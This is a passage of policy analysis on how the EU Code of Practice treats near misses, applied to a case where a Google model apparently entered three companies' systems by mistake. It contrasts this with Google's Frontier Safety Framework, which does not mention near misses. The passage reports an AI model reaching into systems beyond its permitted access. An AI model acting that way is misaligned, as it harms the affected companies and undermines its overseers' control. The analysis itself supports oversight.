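Even if the incidents were not serious, they look like near misses, which the Code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A near miss doesn't need its own report to the AI Office, but it can be a reason to update a Model Report, including for similar models, and to reassess the Code Framework if it suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. Despite its view that no harm occurred, Google would therefore still have to ask whether a model that entered three companies' systems by mistake had exposed a weakness in its own assessments or safeguards. The FSF does not mention near misses.
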